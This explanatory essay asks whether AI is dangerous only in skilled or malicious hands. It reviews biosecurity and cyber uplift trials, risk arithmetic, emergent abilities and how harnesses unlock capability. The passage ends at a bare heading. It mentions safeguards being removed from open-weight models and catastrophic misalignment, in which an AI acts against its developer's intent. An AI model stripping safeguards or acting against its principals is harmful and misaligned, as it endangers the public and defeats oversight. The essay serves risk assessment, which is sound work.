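# Whether AI is dangerous only in skilled or malicious hands

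## The claim and the four kinds of user it sorts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code on request. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write. They can also explain virology and find flaws in software. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over who could do damage with them. A common answer is that AI adds little risk unless the user is skilled or means harm.

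The fair version of this view grants that the models are powerful. It holds that a tool does what its user has the will and the competence to make it do, and that anyone with plenty of both was dangerous before chatbots existed. Hardly anyone wants to hurt strangers, and those who do are seldom capable of much. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns about the dangers of AI but agrees with part of this argument. He writes that a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. He thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, because someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose.

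Much of the dangerous information was public, too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime. Lawmakers thus took roughly the same position as the claim, worrying more about intent than about the instructions. Laboratory work also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, so a web page could not pass it on.

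### Four users and two readings

Sorting users by skill and intent gives four kinds. Skill means training in the dangerous field itself, before any help from AI, so a good virologist may count as unskilled at breaking into networks. Malice means wanting to harm someone, so a careless or greedy user counts as benign.

| | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | A person who cannot program and has a chatbot write an app for personal use | A "script kiddie", who attacks computers with tools that other people wrote |
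| High skill | A member of L0pht, the hacker group that testified to the US Senate in 1998 | Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001 |

The app-maker stands for the ordinary user, who is neither skilled in a dangerous field nor trying to cause harm. The two hackers come from *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, published in *The Guardian* in June 2026. Seven members of L0pht told a Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim Schneier considers part truth and part bravado. Script kiddies understood neither computers nor security, but the number of potential attackers still grew once ready-made attack tools spread. Ivins is one of Amodei's examples of a rare type. The others are Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded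 the FBI for nearly 20 years while he sent bombs, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one.

Taken literally, the claim is modest. If danger requires skill *or* malice, only unskilled, benign users are safe, and the script kiddie is still a potential danger. This is the weak form of the claim. The strong form requires both skill *and* malice, which leaves only skilled, malicious users like Ivins as potential dangers. With D for danger, S for skill and M for malice, the weak form is D → (S or M) and the strong form is D → (S and M).

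The strong form implies the weak one, so any case that refutes the weak form refutes both. Such a case needs someone like the app-maker, who has neither skill nor bad intent but still does serious harm through AI. An unskilled attacker whom AI makes dangerous refutes only the strong form. The claim is reassuring mainly because the strong form rules out danger from unskilled people with violent wishes, the group that a new and easy tool might be expected to help most.

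Amodei draws from an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy the idea that large-scale destruction requires "both motive and ability". This is close to a truism, although it sounds like the strong form. Anyone who destroys something on purpose must want to and be able to. People disagree about whether ability still comes only from skill. Schneier thinks that "skill" and "ability" meant the same thing for most of history and that computers have separated them. A script kiddie, for example, has ability without skill. If AI gives many more people ability without skill, the strong form will be false, even though deliberate destruction will still require motive and ability.

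### How it could fail

AI may supply the skill a user lacks. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a research paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues on whether models let people "perform better than with internet-only resources". Suppose that untrained people complete 40 of 100 tasks with a search engine and 45 with a chatbot. The uplift is five tasks, regardless of how knowledgeable the chatbot sounds.

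Most uplift research is about novices, people with little or no training in the relevant field, though researchers define the term differently from study to study. Amodei writes that models without safeguards are probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a STEM degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. That person is a novice at virology but has much more technical training than the average member of the public. Amodei expects the help to resemble technical support, with the model diagnosing problems and suggesting fixes over weeks or months, and this worries him more than the facts a model could supply.

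An AI tool can also do harm that its user did not want. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people, but they still have to act on the answer. An agent takes the actions itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web.

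The model cannot do this alone, because it only produces output such as text. The rest comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, explain how this works for programming. Developers train the model to write commands in a fixed format, such as one for saving a file. The harness gives the model the user's request and the relevant files, searches its output for these commands, carries them out and repeats the process. The same model may therefore be harmless in a chat window and hazardous in a harness with access to a company's servers, so a judgment about the danger of "AI" is incomplete unless it considers the harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agents as the greater hazard because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

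The claim could also fail if harms too small to notice in one conversation add up across very many. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them. At the paper's assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 such conversations daily. This figure counts conversations with the potential for harm, not people harmed, so it illustrates how a small rate adds up better than it measures the damage. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that no single user was dangerous, but that defends a claim about people and does little to show that the technology is safe in ordinary hands.

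Supplied skill threatens only the strong form of the claim, because the person who receives it and does damage is malicious. Unwanted harm and accumulated harm also threaten the weak form, because both can arise with low-skill, benign users. This division roughly matches the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across a society.

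### A claim with a date on it

Every version of the claim is about the tools that exist when someone makes it, so it can be true when made and become false within a year as the tools change.

In biology, the evidence has changed since 2024. That year the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the few studies then available gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did, in a passage quoted by Katja Grace and colleagues in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*. During 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is much weaker than finding that the models did help. Amodei goes further and says that Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 pointed to substantial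 uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success, though this is a company's assessment of its own product. In November 2026 *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported that the models in a 2025 laboratory trial had often given novices wrong advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of what held those novices back, it is becoming less of an obstacle.

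The interval may be shorter for hacking. In a 2026 statement that Schneier quotes, the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". In an earlier essay, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier expected AI to eventually excel at the work of an attack and thought it could turn rare expertise into a commodity. By June 2026, he was writing that most current systems can carry out cyberattacks automatically.

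Safeguards make the claim harder to date, because whether it holds depends on company policy as well as on what a model can do. They include refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop misuse. Amodei describes one of Anthropic's, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to bioweapons. No law requires a company to keep paying for such filters, which he says take up close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

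The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall it or watch how people use it, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. The gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore determines how long safeguards can keep the claim true. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, while Schneier thinks that smaller open models, especially several running together, are already as good. Schneier offers no measurement for that, but even a gap of a few months means that safeguards can keep the claim true only briefly.

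The claim can also become truer over time. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour, would have this effect regardless of what information the models can provide.

### Who leans which way

Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards reassurance but do not make the claim themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and locate harm in how people use it. Their example is a fraudulent email. A model asked for a persuasive message has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so they want the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against the intent of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They reason that a system that badly misread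 its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

But they are closer to the other side on accumulated harm. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality and the erosion of social trust become "far more important" than catastrophic risks. They blame these harms on people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, most of whom belong in the benign column of the table.

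Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay also concedes more than the label "normal" might suggest. They "agree that AI poses misuse risks", and they point out that an attacker, unlike a firm, does not have to wait for slow organisational change to use a new tool. They are reassured about biology because an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio dispute the need for tacit know-how, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

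The cybercrime paper found that AI coding tools mostly help criminals who already have skill, and Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh, one of its three authors, tells industry "Don't panic yet". That message has circulated without the warning that follows it. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, Collier goes on to say that the immediate danger comes from companies and members of the public who adopt poorly secured AI systems, exposing themselves to catastrophic attacks that take "little effort or skill". On his account, well-meaning users create vulnerabilities that unskilled criminals exploit, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim and awkward even for the weak form.

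Schneier concedes that today's AI systems "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers", but writes that they can increasingly act with minimal prompting. He worries more about people who get dangerous abilities from AI without going through long professional training. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but he argues that murderous doctors are rare because their training also instils a moral code. Amodei shares the worry but explains the rarity differently, by the kind of person who finishes a doctorate and what that person stands to lose.

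Amodei says the best objection to his view is one he has rarely seen raised. People whom models could in principle help carry out a biological attack may never attempt one, because it might infect them, is hard to aim, and takes months of careful work, for which most disturbed individuals lack the patience. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and some terrorists are patient.

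One reason to be wary of such warnings is commercial. Hughes and colleagues call talk of all-powerful AI "criti-hype", which they think attracts investment and strengthens the case for rules that only large companies can meet. That is a reason to want evidence from outside the companies, but it does not show that the warning is wrong. Amodei's forecast is also less dramatic than his examples. He would bet against biological attacks following as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about the cumulative chance of one across millions of people and several years.

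## How danger depends on skill and intent, and why it can rise suddenly

Amodei's worry about a small chance spread over millions of people comes down to a multiplication:

expected attacks = people × share who intend harm × share of those who are able × chance of success

"Expected" here means a long-run average, so 0.1 expected attacks a year is about one a decade. The third factor is the share of people intending harm who have the necessary ability, which may differ from the share of the whole population with that ability. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the two shares differ.

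Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, says that very few people have both the expertise and the wish to develop a chemical or biological weapon. He then supposes that a future model can advise its user as well as a human expert could. Everyone with access to the model would then have an expert adviser, so the third factor would rise, and probably the fourth too, even if nobody's wishes had changed. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

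### A billion people and a falling bar

An invented example shows how fast the third factor can move. Take one billion people, of whom one in a million, or 1,000, would carry out some terrible act if they could. Suppose that skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the 1,000 are on average neither more nor less skilled than everyone else. The act needs a level of skill some number of standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one of the average.)

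| Skill needed, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of people who have it | Expected number both able and willing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 23 |

With the bar at 4 standard deviations, this world probably contains no dangerous person, and one would have to search about 32 such worlds to find one. With the bar at 2, it contains 23. The number rose because a tool lowered the bar by two standard deviations, while people's malice and talent stayed the same.

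Lowering the bar has the largest proportional effect where the bar starts highest. Lowering it from 4 to 3 multiplies the number of dangerous people by about 43, from 3 to 2 by about 17, and from 2 to 1 by only 7. So the fact that almost nobody can do something today is weak evidence that modest help would be harmless.

The numbers in the table are made up. Nobody knows how many people would release a plague if they could, and skill at virology surely doesn't follow a bell curve, since most people have none and a few thousand have a great deal. If there is a gap between the trained and the untrained, help from AI would make hardly anyone newly capable until it covered the whole gap, and then it would make many people capable at once. That would make the rise more sudden than in the table.

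### Whether skilled people are less likely to want harm

In the example, skill and intent are independent, but in reality they may not be. People willing to do harm would be less skilled than average if Schneier is right about the moral code that comes with training, or if Amodei is right about the kind of person who finishes a doctorate. If the 1,000 people in the example average one standard deviation below everyone else in skill, the expected numbers fall to 0.0003, 0.03 and 1.4.

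This is a real protection, but it weakens as the bar comes down. The negative correlation cuts the number of dangerous people by a factor of 110 with the bar at 4, but only 17 with the bar at 2. The protection could weaken further if people get the ability from a tool without the training. Schneier adds that such people often belong to no professional community and follow none of its rules.

The correlation may also go in the opposite direction. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) builds a more detailed version of the multiplication for one scenario. In it, one to five attackers use a virus to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti divides potential attackers by education. About 150,000 people in the world have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to try, and about 20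 million have the money and a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). He guesses that 20% of the doctorate holders and 1% of the graduates could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Allowing for practical obstacles outside the laboratory leaves about 22,000 doctorate holders and 100,000 graduates, along with 49,000 people with neither qualification.

Righetti then gives the doctorate holders ten times the graduates' rate of intent, 0.3 per million people a year compared with 0.03. In his model, they make up about an eighth of the people who could carry out an attack but account for most of the yearly likelihood of one. He sets their rate higher because a trained biologist is more likely to think of an attack, and because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. Someone who expects three months of effort and a 20% chance of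 success has more reason to start than someone who expects a year of effort and a 1% chance.

If the second reason is right, AI would raise intent as well as ability, because success would look more likely to people who had never considered trying. Righetti's AI scenario therefore doubles the rate of intent for everyone without a doctorate. It also assumes that models help with planning and enable a further 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The yearly likelihood of an epidemic rises less, about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that he still considers less inclined to try.

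These figures are one analyst's judgments about a model that did not exist when he wrote, and they assume no new safeguards. His 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

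Intent is the factor that more research is least likely to clarify. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that many people and groups would be motivated if the means were widely available. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed considered the motive exceptionally rare. The historical record can't settle this, because attacks would have been rare whether few people were willing or many were willing but incapable, and the difference would become visible only once the ability had spread.

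Righetti's focus on lone attackers also has critics. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who say this focus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Nelson had compared weak and strong attackers in an earlier paper.

### Ten steps in a row

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) treats an attack as a chain of steps that an actor must pass one after another. Few actors are powerful and a great many are weak, and the chance of passing a step rises with power. The main result is that if an attack does happen, the culprit is probably one of the powerful few. As the number of steps falls, though, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. The paper does not model intent as depending on skill, so it leaves open how the two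 are related.

For example, suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 50% chance of passing each step of a task, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If the task has ten steps, the weak group can expect about one success in total and the strong group about 3.5. If it has five steps, the weak group can expect about 31 and the strong group about 6. The strong group can expect more successes than the weak group once the task has about eight steps.

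A model can shorten the chain of steps by doing one for its user. It can also make each step more reliable, which has an effect that is easy to underestimate. If a task has ten steps and a person or a machine gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Reliability per step | Whole task succeeds | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
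|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 30 |

The last column stays near zero for a long time. Raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.6 most likely still leaves 50 attempts without a single success, while the same increase from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about a dozen successes. Steady progress on each step therefore looks like a sudden gain in the ability to complete the whole task to someone who watches only that column.

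Real tasks differ from this model in ways that mostly favour the attacker. Righetti does a similar calculation with 14 steps and a 3% error rate taken from surgery, which gives a 65% chance of success, and warns that treating steps as independent makes the answer too low. A surgeon whose first ten operations went well is probably a good surgeon, so the eleventh is likelier than average to go well. Similarly, if half of a group gets each step right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, about 17% of the group will finish a ten-step task, nearly all of them from the better half. The group's average reliability is 0.5, for which the table gives a success rate of 0.1%.

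People can also repeat a failed step if they have the patience. Righetti assumes that of those who put a month into such a project, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. In a survey he draws on, the median forecast of a STEM graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. From these figures, he calculates that 63% of the predicted successes come from people who keep going for at least a year. AI that helped only the most dedicated would therefore reach few people. To make a large difference, it would have to help novices succeed within three to six months, while many more of them are still trying, and he considers that a comparatively high bar.

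### When one step holds up the rest

The steep rise in the table depends on all ten steps improving together. When Sandberg and Nelson made the steps unequal, they found that the most difficult one was the main limit. People who doubt that AI adds much to biological risk often make a similar argument. Suppose nine steps are manageable but the tenth succeeds only 1% of the time, because it needs tacit knowledge or a material that nobody will sell to a stranger. The whole task can then never succeed more than 1% of the time, however good the advice on the other nine. Raising the success rate of each of those nine from 90% to 95% lifts the total from 0.39% to 0.63%, whereas the same improvement in the chain of ten equal steps lifted it from 35% to 60%.

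This argument is a better explanation of why little has happened so far than a reason to expect that little will happen in future. Suppose a task has nine ordinary steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one hard step. If something raises the chance of success on the hard step from 1% to 90%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.63% to 57%. Years of progress on the ordinary steps would have had almost no visible effect until then, and would take effect all at once. The argument is also weaker for complete beginners than for people who have nearly mastered the ordinary steps, because beginners can still improve a lot on those steps, even if the hard one limits their overall chance of success.

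Montague (2023) makes the boldest case for a bottleneck in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He believes that finding out whether a newly designed organism will spread in the real world is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He argues that spread depends far more on an organism's surroundings than on its genes, so nobody can predict it from the design. He compares this to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information, which no amount of intelligence makes possible. On his account, AI does not make this step easier, and only a well-funded programme intent on harm could get past it.

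Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as having shown that the many weak actors pose most of the danger, but *Who Should We Fear More* reaches that result only for short chains. This matters little to his own argument, which rests on reasoning about ecosystems and offers no measurements to support the very large multiples. The argument's scope matters more, because it concerns novel organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. Righetti asks about known viruses and a much smaller disaster, for which the uncertainty about spread reduces to one factor, a roughly 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. A step that blocks one kind of harm can therefore merely lower the odds of another.

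Tacit knowledge is more often proposed as the hard step, and Righetti's interviewees disagreed strongly about it. Some believed that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources and courses. Those who think it is hard point out that new students need months to carry out a protocol, even under supervision. Others reply that many of the case studies behind this view date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the techniques have become simpler since. Many interviewees also doubted that any single step stops everyone. They preferred to picture defences as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer has holes and removing several does far more damage than removing one.

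Past predictions that these skills would soon become common give the sceptics some support. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) collects a few, including a 2003 article that announced the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and a 2008 article that imagined a world in which practically anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. Such forecasts were based on the falling price of tools and underestimated the work of using them. AI differs from cheaper tools because a user can ask it what went wrong. Experiments are needed to show whether its answers are good enough, and the 2025 laboratory trial that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined in effect tested the bottleneck argument.

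If the hard step is obtaining a material, good advice may not be enough. Karnofsky writes that "no AI risk is only about AI" and suggests that strict enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might contain the danger. Such controls let a government deliberately keep a bottleneck in place. Hacking has fewer obvious points where a government could do this. Most of the work happens on a screen, a failed command is usually easy to repeat, and no step requires manual skill, so the chain of roughly equal steps probably describes a cyberattack better than a biological one.

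### The argument over emergent abilities

AI researchers have also disputed whether abilities arrive suddenly, and their dispute involved the same arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On short arithmetic problems, for example, models of many sizes scored close to zero, but beyond a certain size the scores rose sharply.

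In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced many of the jumps to the scoring rule. The usual rule for arithmetic gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets a five-digit answer right with probability about p⁵, so as p rises smoothly, the score stays low and then climbs steeply. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, arithmetic scores improved gradually instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned that strict scoring might disguise gradual gains.

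Later work has not settled the dispute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction reached a certain quality, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the jump in performance appear earlier. They used this to predict whether models built with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. This gives developers some warning, but they have often increased computing power by more than that from one generation to the next.

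Many serious harms follow an all-or-nothing scoring rule. A person who completes nine of the ten steps towards a working weapon has no weapon, just as a model with one wrong digit has no correct answer. A jump in completed attacks would therefore be a jump in harm, even if every underlying skill had improved smoothly. But Schaeffer and colleagues' result implies that measuring the separate steps could often reveal the jump in advance when counting finished attacks could not. Some other harms don't require complete success. An intruder who fails to reach a computer network's main database may still steal a few thousand passwords, so the damage from such crimes should rise more gradually.

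### Ability that was already there

Danger can rise even when a model stays the same, if somebody finds a better way to use it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model arithmetic word problems. It solved 17.7% of one set, and 78.7% when they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Nobody had retrained the model, so anyone who had tested it only with plain questions would have badly underestimated it.

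A harness can have a similar effect on longer tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, presents one for programming and tests it on real faults in public software. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, repaired 1.3% of the faults when given some relevant files and one attempt at a fix. With a harness that let it search the code, edit files, run programs and see the results, the same model repaired 12.5%. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed many such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), and estimated that most of them improved results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

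The ten-step chain shows how the gain can be so large. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes all ten in a single run 0.1% of the time. If a harness detects failed steps and allows up to three independent tries at each, the chance of getting past any one step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all ten rises to 26%. Retrying works only where failures are visible and harmless to repeat, which is often true of software and much less often of laboratory work.

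Building a good harness takes skill, but using one may take very little. One competent programmer can write and publish it, and thousands of people who could never have written it can then run it, as script kiddies did with other people's attack tools. The share of willing people who are able, one of the factors in the basic multiplication, can therefore rise in a week without a new model and without anyone learning anything about hacking. A defender of the claim could point out that a skilled person is still involved, but that is little comfort, since the programmer may have meant the harness for honest security testing and may never meet the people who misuse it.

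This also limits what a test before release can establish. Testers find out what a model can do with the instructions and harness they have at the time, and someone else may get better results six months later. A model can therefore cross the danger threshold in a company's policy after testing ends. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can test it again and tighten its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the company can't tighten the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded, and those copies can be used with the better harness.

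## Trials in biology: do novices do better with AI?

In experiments on uplift, researchers give two groups the same task and internet access, and give one group an AI model as well. The studies so far differ mainly in how closely the task resembles real laboratory work. Participants wrote plans in the earliest studies, solved problems on a computer in a later one, and worked at a laboratory bench in one large trial.

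### Plans on paper

In 2024 the research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, and the plans written with a chatbot were not significantly better or worse than those written without one. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests. OpenAI's study of the same year used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions and recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Both groups scored higher with the model, but by less than one point out of ten, and chance could explain the difference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and Casper, 2025) reviewed the literature of that period and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. All of these findings concern models that are now more than two years old, so they carry little weight for current ones.

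Anthropic ran planning trials for the Claude models it released in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of steps. Anthropic's main finding, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, was that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures.

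The gain is often quoted as 2.53 times. Deloitte was marking written plans, so the figure compares marks. It doesn't mean that people with Claude were 2.53 times as likely to end up with a weapon. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a fatal mistake. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage that The Stack quotes, that both of its new models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

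### Questions on a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a wider range of problems, drawn from eight collections of test questions and computing exercises relevant to biosecurity. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing exercises, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading models from 2025 and check the models' answers against one another.

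Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper also gives the gain as "4.16× more accurate", which is easy to misread because it is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and 17% to odds of 17 to 83, or 0.205. Their ratio is 3.9, and rounding in the two percentages probably explains the difference from 4.16.

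An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common. A rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although only 1.6 times as many people succeed. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is large even at the lower end. The estimate depends heavily on ten people who each answered many questions, so it is better evidence about the questions than about how novices in general would do.

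On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7% and novices without it scored 5.1%. Expert virologists scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. In most of the tests with scores for all the groups, the best model alone did better than the novices using models. The novices were evidently discarding some good answers or failing to ask for them, so the study may understate what a more trusting or more practised user would have achieved. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since almost 90% of those with AI showed no sign of trouble with them.

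On one long virology design exercise, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a difference too small to show that either group did better. Everyone who attempted the exercise had received the published paper it was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, where AI would have helped most. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio similarly sees a stark difference between typing a question and getting all the information put together, and searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

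If that is the explanation, much of the help that novices get with on-screen tasks is in finding and assembling published knowledge, and a novice who already has the key paper needs that help less. Another possible explanation is that the organisers accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the version they gave to people, and that the models sometimes refused to help.

### Eight weeks at the bench

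None of these participants had to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of novices who had to do that work themselves. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Righetti, who built the GovAI risk model, was one of the paper's two senior authors. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

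The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. About four-fifths were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and half of all participants were studying a biological subject, so the "novices" were mostly science students new to lab work. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked by a firewall.

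They then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, gave them a long inventory that included irrelevant materials, and let them try as often as they liked. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

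| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The main measure, in the last row, was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although growing cells came close, at 68.8% for the AI group and 55.3% for the internet group. That gap was wider and reached significance among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but attendance was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

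People with AI usually got further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI more likely helps than not, but it could be a slight handicap. The researchers turned to this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

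The 1.4 is a ratio of success rates and the 4.16 from the computer-based study is an odds ratio, so the two aren't directly comparable. For growing cells, the ratio of success rates is 1.25, while the odds ratio from the same figures is about 1.8. Using the same measure for both studies would narrow the gap between them a little, but most of it would remain.

### What four against five can rule out

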